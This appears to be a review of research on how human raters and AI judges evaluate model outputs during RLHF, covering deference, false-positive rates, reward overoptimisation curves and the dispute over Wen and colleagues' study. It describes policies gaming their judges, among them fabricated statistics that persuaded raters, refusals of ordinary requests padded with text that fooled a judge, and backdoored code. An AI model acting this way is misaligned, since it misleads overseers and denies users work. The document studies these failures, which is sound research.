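Experts may also not know how much a model has influenced them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent that randomly favoured one of two defensible options. The specialists chose the option the agent favoured in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Because both options were defensible, this figure measures deference rather than error. When the specialists were asked to justify their choices, only 15% mentioned the agent in any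 answer. Asking raters what persuaded them is therefore an unreliable way to find out whether they checked an output independently.

Letting people research an answer may not help them catch its errors, because they may look for evidence that supports it. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from their collection of planted errors, participants could research the claims in long GPT-4 answers online. They became more confident in the answers after doing the research, even when the answers were wrong, whether they worked unaided or with research guidance from GPT-4. The guidance gave no overall advantage. The paper limits these negative results to the simple methods and settings it tested.

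The 2025 preprint of *Confirmation bias* describes another experiment, in which reading the model's arguments for both possible answers helped people when the model was wrong but didn't improve accuracy overall. This fits the idea that people check better when they have an alternative to consider. Sonnet's lists of candidates didn't help in this way in Shi and colleagues' study, so the effect probably depends on how well the model argues for the right answer.

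The same researchers reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' experiment, in which participants outscored the model they were questioning. On the factual exam questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly, though this may be because people talked longer about harder questions. But Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants relied on their own knowledge when they could and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy can beat the model only while people can correctly answer some questions that the model gets wrong.

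Shi and colleagues' results on factual questions are weak evidence that AI help can discourage people from using sources. The questions came from a benchmark designed for models with web search, and unassisted groups answered about 80% of the held-out ones correctly. Across the full set, accuracy was 26.3 points lower when Sonnet supplied candidate answers without using search. People may have chosen one of these candidates instead of looking the answer up, but nobody recorded whether they searched.

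The effect of pay is the least certain. Shi and colleagues paid $15 for a session they expected to take an hour and didn't vary the amount. Recchia and colleagues included a bonus for good answers in their design because, they wrote, its effectiveness in this kind of oversight was understudied. Pay might affect how carefully raters check answers, since a participant in the coding study said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve careful checking. But a bonus can't give raters knowledge they lack, and one based on agreement with other raters could reward shared mistakes.

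### When errors are rare

Raters who seldom see an error have less reason to look for one. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom said they checked an AI's work at first but stopped once it seemed reliable. The coding experiment gives a tentative measure of this effect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, compared with 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

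The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Across all tasks, participants caught 39% of silent defects before a visible failure and 40% after one, so any increase in their vigilance was brief.

Inattention isn't the only way that rarity can raise the FPR. A fully attentive rater who wants to give as many correct verdicts as possible should demand less evidence before approving when nearly all outputs are correct. In the equal-spread model from signal detection theory, the criterion that gives the most correct verdicts is

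$$k = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-c}{c}\right)$$

where $c$ is the share of outputs that are correct. The next table applies this to raters with the starting $d'$ of 1.81 from the 1,000-output example. Their ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones is the same in every row.

| Correct outputs | Best criterion $k$ | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.22 | 87% | 25% |
| 80% | −0.77 | 95% | 45% |
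| 90% | −1.22 | 98% | 62% |
| 95% | −1.63 | 99% | 77% |

If training took a policy from 60% to 95% correct, these raters would approve three times the share of wrong outputs, even though no error had become more convincing. Real raters don't know the exact share of errors and may adjust less. Random mistakes in an answer key can produce a similar rise in the measured FPR, but they also make $d'$ appear to fall, whereas here $d'$ stays constant and only the criterion moves. Rater inattention would also lower $d'$.

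Experiments tend to include many errors because researchers need enough to measure how often raters miss them. In the coding study, the agent's first attempt was faulty in two-thirds of the tasks. Raters who check a good model's everyday work encounter errors much less often, so they may well miss a larger share of them than study participants do.

### Conditions to hold fixed across checkpoints

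A study that compares checkpoints should vary only the outputs being rated. The time limit, rater pool, pay, instructions, and access to sources and AI help should stay the same. If the AI that helps raters is a copy of the policy, it will change as the policy does, so the study should use one frozen version of it throughout.

The raters' experience has to be comparable too. Before the second round, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects that participants failed to resolve then fell from 72% to 49%, although the experimenters prepared the agent's faults in the same way. If participants had rated an early checkpoint in the first round and a late one in the second, training would have appeared to make the errors easier to catch.

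The number of raters per output matters because a majority vote is usually more accurate than one person's answer. If raters answer yes-or-no questions, are right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote among three is right 78% of the time and a vote among seven is right 87% of the time. Shi and colleagues found that leftover data had given unassisted groups an average of 7.26 responses per factual question, against about 3.15 for assisted groups, which made working without help look better than it was. They removed the extra data.

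They also found a distortion in how their software parsed the answers. On questions about culture, it discarded 25.8% of unassisted responses because of their format, but only 0.08% of responses from the group that worked through Gemini's subtasks. This error produced most of that group's apparent advantage. A study that compares checkpoints should therefore also confirm that it discards the same share of verdicts at each one.

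Researchers can address several of these problems at once by collecting all the verdicts in the same period and mixing the checkpoints, as in an expert audit. Raters then expect errors equally often whichever checkpoint they are judging. Researchers who know the gold labels can also select outputs so that half of those from each checkpoint are wrong. This makes the comparison fairer, but the resulting FPR applies to raters who see many errors. Measuring how often raters approve wrong outputs in normal training requires a second group of raters who see errors at their natural rate.

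When checkpoints are months apart and developers need each one rated as it appears, they can include some of the same old outputs in every round of rating. Like planted errors, these repeated outputs show whether the raters themselves have changed.

### Why a published error rate does not transfer to a new policy

A false-positive rate (FPR) depends on both the raters and the errors they see. In the coding study, participants resolved 75% of the silent defects in the billing task but only 8% of those in a task called "Conflicts". Suppose a policy's errors are split evenly between these two kinds, and raters approve every defect they don't resolve. Their FPR would be about 58%. If training then removed all the errors like those in the billing task, the FPR would rise to 92%, even though the policy would be making fewer errors and the remaining ones would be no harder to spot than before.

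Training on approval could cause such a change, and it could also make the remaining errors more convincing. A rate measured on an older model doesn't reflect either effect. Wen and colleagues therefore tested their human raters on outputs from both before and after training, and studies of judges need to repeat their measurements as training proceeds.

A judge's published accuracy figure can be especially misleading if the policy makes the same kinds of mistakes as the judge, which may do well on a general benchmark and still miss many of the policy's errors. In Shi and colleagues' data, the correlation between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and people's.

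A small error in a borrowed rate can cause a larger error in the estimate of correctness. Suppose raters approve 65% of a new policy's outputs, and a developer estimates the share that is correct using the rates implied by Kaufman and Murali's study, a TPR of 74% and an FPR of 51%. The earlier formula for correctness gives 61%. If the FPR for the new policy is actually 56%, the formula gives 50%. The five-point error in the FPR causes an eleven-point error in the estimate because raters who barely distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones approve both at similar rates.

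## Approval and correctness tracked over the course of training

Researchers track approval and correctness by saving checkpoints during training and having each one answer the same held-out problems. They score every answer twice, once with the rater that supplied the training reward and once with gold labels not used in training. They then plot both scores against the amount of training.

Every checkpoint has to produce its answers the same way. A language model can pick each word at random according to its predicted probabilities, or always take the most likely one. Wang found that one model's accuracy rose by 23 points under random sampling but showed no clear gain when the model always took the most likely word. This happened because training had mostly concentrated the model's samples on answers it was already likely to give.

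### Training steps and KL divergence

Training steps are the easiest unit to plot, but a step changes the policy more in some runs than in others. Many researchers therefore use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the same measure of change that developers use as a penalty during training. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability that a checkpoint gives answer $y$ and $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives it, then

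$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Researchers estimate this divergence by sampling answers from the checkpoint, dividing the checkpoint's probability of writing each answer by the starting model's, and averaging the logarithms of those ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the starting model gives a plain answer half the time and a polished one half the time, and training raises the polished answer's share to 90%. The divergence is $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2$, or about 0.37 nats.

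KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, whatever the direction, so a large change can leave both approval and correctness unaffected, while a small, targeted one can affect both. Plotting the curves against training steps as well is therefore useful.

### Gold reward models and the 2022 curves

Each point on such a curve needs many labels, which is expensive if people supply them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models on those labels. Then they optimised a policy against a small reward model and used the gold model to check whether the answers were improving.

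They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest, with no change to the policy itself. In both cases the gold score first rose and later fell while the small model's score went on rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score, measured from its starting value:

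$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon the small model's errors offset that climb. The peak comes at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. Best-of-$n$ has therefore lost all its gains when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning when it reaches about 7.4 times. The gold-score formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the start, where it would be infinitely steep.

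Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it then fit new results for $n$ up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The KL divergence for best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the new results extended the curve from about 6 nats to 10. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so KL divergence isn't suitable for comparing different optimisation methods.

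A fall in the gold score is more informative than a widening gap. Suppose the reward were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for high reward would then partly select for lucky noise, and each extra point of reward would bring only

$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

points of quality. With equal variances that is half a point. The gap between reward and quality would keep growing, but quality would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the small model's mistakes on answers unlike those it was trained on.

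In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A KL penalty only made training stop sooner on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, although the paper warns that this result may depend on its settings. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, which is some evidence against the idea that stronger policies exploit a fixed reward faster. But the paper tested only two policy sizes, and it expects that its scaling laws might break down for models able to actively manipulate the reward.

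The main limitation is that the gold model's scores were correct by definition. The curves measure how a reward model departs from this stand-in rater, but they can't show whether the policy has learned to mislead the rater. Gao and colleagues mention the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball as a case their set-up leaves out.

They also found no tidy law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model the gain in true quality can't exceed

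$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among answers and $p$ is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The reason is fairly simple. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. Nobody can use the comparisons to pick out anything better than that, however hard they optimise.

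The revision ties the KL limit, which developers otherwise find by trial, to the number of comparisons $M$ in their data. The limit should grow with $\log M$, so doubling the number of comparisons should raise it by only about 0.7 nats. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best gold score closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, although $\log M$ fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, without training a policy or using human preferences. Their formula gives an upper bound on the gain, so it doesn't describe how far quality falls after the peak.

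### Approval rises while correctness stays flat

When a task has known answers, researchers can check correctness against them instead of relying on another model's opinion. Zhou had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer primary-school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training then made the model more likely to give the kinds of answers it had accepted. The table gives results on 1,319 held-out problems. The first two rows are averages over three runs, and the last two come from the run with the mildest effect.

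| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers approved (FPR) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| TPR − FPR | 0.31 | 0.06 |

Accuracy was this low because Zhou switched off the policy's step-by-step reasoning and made it reply in a fixed format, to leave plenty of wrong answers for training to work on. The same model solves about 93% of these problems when it can reason freely. In a single run with reasoning allowed, on a related set of problems where the policy began at 84% correct, the approval gap after training was only about 9 points. The 74-point gap therefore shows what can happen when a policy is usually wrong, and is not a forecast for ordinary training.

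In that setting, the result is unlikely to be due only to the judge becoming more lenient as it trained, even though the judge was the model in training. Zhou also scored the answers with a frozen copy of the original judge, and on a subset of 128 problems that copy's FPR rose from 65% to 89%. The number of wrong answers barely changed, which largely rules out the explanation that training just removed the errors the judge used to catch.

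Zhou also ran a gold-reward control, which used the same training recipe but rewarded correct answers instead of approved ones. The approval gap hardly changed, so the judge's reward caused the inflated approval. The control is much weaker evidence that the judge's reward held back learning, because the restricted policy's accuracy rose by only 3 points even when training rewarded correct answers.

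The FPR on the policy's answers also rose for other judges, from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge, from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge, and from 57% to 77% for a Qwen judge more than three times the policy's size. The original judge's FPR was 72% when Zhou only told it to recompute the answer, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was checking. This method works only if the judge can do the task. On programming problems, it made the smallest judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, slightly worse.

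A flat gold curve supports only the conclusion that the rise in approval on these problems didn't come from better answers. Establishing even that takes several runs. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma policy, approval rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy, and didn't rise in the other two. Either of those two runs alone would have suggested that the problem didn't occur.

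### Correctness peaks and then falls

Kenton and colleagues used a more capable policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and let it reason before answering. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen throughout training. On its own, the judge model solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

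When the judge was the only source of reward, accuracy rose to 72.6% and then declined, while the reward kept climbing. The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) fell steadily. By 30% of the way through training, one tactic for exploiting the judge appeared in about 90% of answers, and by 60% of the way through, it appeared in nearly all of them.

Kenton and colleagues compared this with debate, in which a second copy of the policy criticises each solution before the judge votes. The critic's reward is one minus the solver's, so its reward increases when it persuades the judge that the solution is wrong. The team also ran a gold-reward control.

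| Source of reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| Gold labels | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the gold labels. It made a bigger practical difference after the peak, because accuracy under debate held up for many more steps and developers without gold labels would probably train past the peak.

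Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but the size of its advantage is less certain. They acknowledge that the 99.9% figure is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent. There was only one gold-reward run, and its training reward dipped about 40% of the way through, although its accuracy on held-out problems had apparently levelled off by then. The debate runs also used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so some of their stability over the same number of steps may come from slower learning. Plotting the results against KL divergence would help to show whether it does. Slower learning alone wouldn't easily explain the higher peak.

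Debate can fail too. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing long criticisms, which the judge favoured.

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. With this weaker judge, the policy trained on the judge's verdicts alone learned to exploit it faster. Debate slowed the exploitation, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further, bringing accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the standard judge.

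In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on the same kind of primary-school problems, using the model itself as the judge. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90%, almost exactly as it did in matching runs rewarded with gold labels. With much longer training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. If they had stopped before the drop, the judge would have seemed as good as an answer key.

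Averaging the verdicts of four different models gave a smoother reward but ended in the same late collapse. Telling the judge the right answers to 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and with 1% accuracy declined only slightly.

That is few labels for a large benefit, but the result may depend on the form of the reward. The logarithm of a probability near zero is a very large negative number, so one confident rejection can outweigh many approvals. A reward that runs from 0 to 1 might need more labels.

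A gold curve that rises and then falls is evidence of overoptimisation. It indicates that approval was a useful guide at first, and that something more systematic than random noise later made it harmful. The apparent damage depends on which checkpoint the researchers report. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories and had a separate gold judge score them every ten steps. The scores were Elo ratings, calculated from wins in pairwise comparisons, as in chess. One policy, trained with a specially prepared judge, peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. Another, trained with an unprepared version of the same judge, had a lower peak but scored 542 at step 460. Preparing the judge therefore seems to help if researchers compare the peaks, but to hurt if they compare the scores at step 460.

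*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar case, comparing policies that learned to operate a phone under different judges. At each policy's best checkpoint, the one trained with GPT-5.2 as judge succeeded on 42.6% of the easier tasks, and the one trained with a Qwen judge succeeded on 39.9%. At the final checkpoint, they tied on the full set of tasks. Picking the best checkpoint requires gold labels, so for tasks without them, the final checkpoint better indicates what developers would end up with.

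These two studies give different results on whether a judge's accuracy before training predicts the quality of the policy it trains. In the phone experiment, more accurate judges generally produced better policies. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, yet judges that answered directly trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge had also been trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, testing a judge on old outputs does not replace tracking approval and correctness during training.

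### Both curves rise

A rise in both approval and correctness suggests that training worked. Showing such a rise requires a measure of correctness separate from the judge's score, and some studies have only the judge's score on held-out problems. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports that this score rose along with the training reward, which is evidence that the policy did not merely memorise its training problems. But the same judge produced both scores, and the paper acknowledges that it has no independent measurements of the judge's reliability.

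Kenton and colleagues found that the gap between training and held-out reward was much smaller when the reward came from a judge than when it came from gold labels. They infer that learning to convince a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does. A policy may be able to exploit the same weakness in the judge on almost any problem, while a mathematical technique helps with only some. Held-out approval can therefore rise smoothly while the policy is exploiting the judge.

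*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) has better support. It trained a model on factual questions and compared judges' verdicts with human labels for 100 answers before training and 100 after. At both stages, no judge approved an answer that the human annotators had rejected, so the higher scores after training probably reflect better answers. The sample is too small to rule out a low error rate. Even if all 100 answers at one stage had been wrong, zero false approvals would be compatible with a false positive rate of about 3%, and the limit is higher if fewer answers were wrong. The checking was also easy, since the judges' instructions came from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions whose grader compares each answer with a known one.

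The result is much less certain when the gold labels come from another model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed the 2022 design with general requests such as writing tasks. Their gold judge was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, then trained policies on the smaller judges' approval.

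When the smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first, most policies eventually received the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the gold judge peaked and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. With judges that reasoned first, both scores rose. The gold judge's scores climbed slowly for roughly 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply.

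Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the gold judge itself had been misled, though the curves alone would suggest that reasoning judges had succeeded. The best-scoring policy, based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, refused ordinary requests, including one for a short essay on personal habits, and added text that led the judge to rate the refusal highly. It did this consistently across the more than 100 answers they inspected. They rewrote the judge's instructions several times to target this trick, but the judge still failed to detect it.

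The same policy also did well with another judge. It scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares answers, while Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. Policies that started from two other models didn't do as well, so the most extreme result comes from one starting model.

This may be because Liu and colleagues trained the successful reasoning judges on the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. When they trained reasoning judges without the written reasoning, the policies earned high scores only from the judge that trained them. Learning to reason like the gold judge may have given the small judge the same weaknesses, so that answers that fooled it also fooled the large one. Reading even a small random sample of the answers would have shown that this policy was fooling the judges.

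Even when the gold labels are sound, average accuracy can miss a loss on one kind of question. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models in 814 runs to answer factual questions or decline. When a judge wrongly approved a single answer, the policy memorised it for that question only, but a judge's error about a whole kind of question spread to new questions of that kind. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the policy learned to decline 98% of new questions about them. Neither its overall accuracy nor the overall share of questions it declined revealed the loss.

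If both curves rise, we can therefore say that the policy improved on average, on problems like those tested, up to the last checkpoint measured. The curves don't show that the raters are still catching errors, because the FPR can rise while a policy improves, as it did in the example of 1,000 outputs. The FPR belongs on the same plot, as a third curve, with the results broken down by kind of question wherever there are enough labels.

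## The main experiment with human raters and the dispute over it

Most of these curves come from studies in which a language model did the rating. Wen and colleagues instead had people rate answers from before and after training. They compared the ratings with gold labels and found that people approved far more of the wrong answers after training. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025, and researchers often cite it as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. In 2026, ICLR published a critique by three researchers who had set out to build on the experiment. They found that on one of the experiment's two tasks, neither the policy nor the reward model had the text needed to answer most of the questions.

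### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answers. Wen and colleagues cut the four options for each question to two, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The policy had to choose one and write an argument for it.

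The programming task came from APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each. Llama 2 answered the reading questions and Deepseek-Coder wrote the programs. Each first learned to imitate existing examples and then trained to maximize an automatic reward with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

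Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task. They trained the "task-specific" one on people's judgments of answers and arguments about QuALITY passages, and the "general" one on about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' replies.

For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they built a substitute. In a pilot study, raters mostly checked programs by writing simple tests, about 2.4 per program, and avoided complicated inputs. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests. This reward later correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59. Two raters' verdicts on the same program correlated at 0.63, so the substitute predicted a rater's verdict almost as well as another rater did.

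### The raters and their instructions

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through the freelance site Upwork. After each person tried ten items, the researchers kept 35 and dropped those who did badly, especially any who agreed with the model blindly. For programming they hired 20 students and kept 10, all experienced in Python.

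Readers had three minutes for each question and could consult the full passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own inputs. Both groups rated their confidence that the output was correct on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. Only ratings above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" counted as a rejection. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts than for wrong ones.

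The raters did not know whether an output came from before or after training. No rater judged the same question twice, because having already worked through the question would have made the second answer easier to judge.

### Approval rose and correctness did not

The table gives results for the 250 questions Wen and colleagues sampled for each task. The error rate is the share of verdicts that disagreed with the gold label.

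| Reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness hardly moved. With the general reward it fell by 1.8 points, so the approval gap grew by 11.2.

These figures also roughly suggest that the raters had not simply become more lenient. The approval gap is wrong approvals minus wrong rejections, and the error rate is their sum. With the general reward, wrong approvals therefore rose by 9.3 points, while wrong rejections fell by only 1.9. If the raters had simply relaxed their standards, wrong rejections would have fallen much more.

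If correctness stayed exactly flat in the other two set-ups, rejections of correct answers didn't change for programs and rose by nearly 5 points for reading with the task-specific reward. The raters had become worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones in all three set-ups.

The people rating the trained policy worked at least as hard as those rating the other policy. Readers used the full three minutes for both policies. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, with more variety.

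The error rate rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reading reward, 76% with the general one and 90% with the programming reward, so the result did not come from a few gullible raters. Paired tests across raters gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The programming result is borderline, which is unsurprising with ten raters. These tests account for differences between raters but not between training runs, and Wen and colleagues report only one trained policy for each reward.

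### Comparing errors on the same questions

Training might have raised the false positive rate (FPR) merely by removing the errors that raters used to catch. To account for this, Wen and colleagues calculated the FPR only on questions that both the starting policy and the trained policy got wrong.

The researchers chose 200 of the 250 questions from those that both policies got right or both got wrong, balancing the two kinds. The other 50 came from questions that only one policy got right. The researchers then reweighted the verdicts to estimate approval, correctness and the error rate for an ordinary mix of questions.

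If half of the 200 answers were wrong, each FPR is based on about 100 answers and has a standard error of about 5 points. The rises of 18 to 24 points are then about three times the standard error of the difference, which is fairly strong evidence that the FPR rose for these particular policies. A sample of this size would not have been enough to detect a rise of 8 or 10 points.

The reading task allows an unusually clean comparison of the two policies' arguments. Each question has only two options, so when both policies are wrong, they have chosen the same answer and can differ only in how they argue for it. In one case, both were wrong about the funding of open-access journals. The starting policy argued in generalities, while the trained policy gave economic estimates that Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated, and the rater agreed with it because of the statistics. More generally,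 the starting policy's arguments often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence, while the trained policy's were consistent.

Matching the questions doesn't control for how programs fail, and two wrong programs for the same problem can fail in quite different ways. The trained policy's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that a rater wrote, while the starting policy's typically failed the first. The programs that passed more of the raters' tests were not always closer to being correct. On one problem, the starting policy's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, and a rater could easily find the fault because it was in a clearly named function. The trained policy's program passed only 26.8%, but its nested loops were hard to follow, and it passed every test the rater tried.

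### The gold-reward control

Wen and colleagues ran a gold-reward control to check whether training makes a policy more persuasive regardless of the reward. People rated the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards.

For programs, this is good evidence that the reward was the cause. The raters also became more confident and better calibrated when they judged the policy trained on gold labels.

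The reading control is harder to interpret because its gold label covered only the choice of answer. The policy got no reward for arguing well, its arguments were generally unconvincing, and raters often chose "unsure", which counted as a rejection. The control shows that the persuasive arguments came from rewarding arguments. It doesn't show whether that reward favoured bad arguments specifically or any well-written argument, because the control included neither kind of reward.

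Training on a gold reward can also make outputs harder to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI models on primary-school mathematics. When they rewarded only correct final answers, the models solved more problems but wrote solutions that people working under a time limit found harder to check. A gold-reward control can therefore affect how well raters judge outputs, so the comparison must also include the starting policy.

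### The missing passages

Wen and colleagues distinguished their work from studies in which researchers deliberately induce misleading behaviour, for example by prompting a model to deceive. They said the behaviour in their study arose under a "standard RLHF pipeline". They also tested a probe, a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It almost perfectly identified faulty code from a model built to write such code when given a hidden cue, but it did little better than guessing on the model they had trained with RLHF. They concluded that methods tested on deliberately misleading models may not work on models that learn to mislead without anyone intending it.

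In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that the pipeline was standard. They reran the reading experiment with the general reward and found that the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting checkpoint published with the original code already chose B in 88.5% of cases. A policy that always answers B scores about 50% on two-option questions without reading anything.

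The cause was in the code, which cut each story to fit a limit of 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average story's length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough to settle the question, and it answered no for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. These figures depend on GPT-4o's judgment, but it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when it had the full story, and even if the figures were off by a few points, most of the shortened stories would still lack the needed information.

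The reward models received the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument, but none of the story. They could learn what a convincing argument sounds like, but they couldn't distinguish genuine quotations from false ones. For most questions, the policy couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so the policy could learn little besides persuasive writing.

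The original paper doesn't discuss either limitation. Its appendix lists no passage among the task-specific reward model's inputs, but it also lists none for the policy, which did receive part of one, so even a careful reader could hardly have worked out what each model was given.

One result in the original paper counts slightly against the strongest form of this criticism. Correctness on the reading task rose when the reward was the gold label. If that run used the same shortened stories, the policy could still learn something about which answers were right, perhaps from the wording of the options or from the minority of stories that contained enough information. It did not learn this from the imperfect rewards.

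### The repaired experiment

Chandna and colleagues then gave both the policy and the reward model the full stories. Llama 2 can read at most 4,096 tokens, so they switched to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which can read far more. They also changed the prompts so that the policy reasoned before it answered instead of afterwards. They instructed the reward model to judge whether the answer was correct and to distrust any quotation that didn't match the story word for word.

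| Run | Full story | Model and prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | No | Original | About 52% to 50% |
| Repaired | Yes | New | 49% to 72% |
| Partly repaired | No | New | Stayed near 50% |

The first row gives Wen and colleagues' result. When Chandna and colleagues reran that set-up, accuracy also fell somewhat while the reward rose. In the repaired run, the reward and accuracy rose together. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish answers within the length limit, since accuracy during training started at 36%, well below the 50% expected from guessing on two-option questions. But finishing more answers can't by itself raise accuracy much above 50%, so most of the rise beyond that must come from using the story.

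The difference between the last two rows is good evidence that access to the story determines whether the policy can learn to be right. Comparing the first and last rows supports the critique less than it seems to. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as a rising reward with falling accuracy, and write that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original reward hacking. But they also report that reward hacking had already disappeared in the partly repaired run, where both models still lacked the text. The missing text therefore can't have been the only cause. The new model or the new prompts must also have made a difference, and Chandna and colleagues did not test these separately.

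The definition also depends heavily on a drop in accuracy of about two points. Wen and colleagues mainly claimed that approval rose without any gain in correctness, which is equally consistent with accuracy staying near 50% or slipping from 52% to 50%. Under the looser definition, which requires only that quality fail to improve, the partly repaired run would count as reward hacking if its reward rose.

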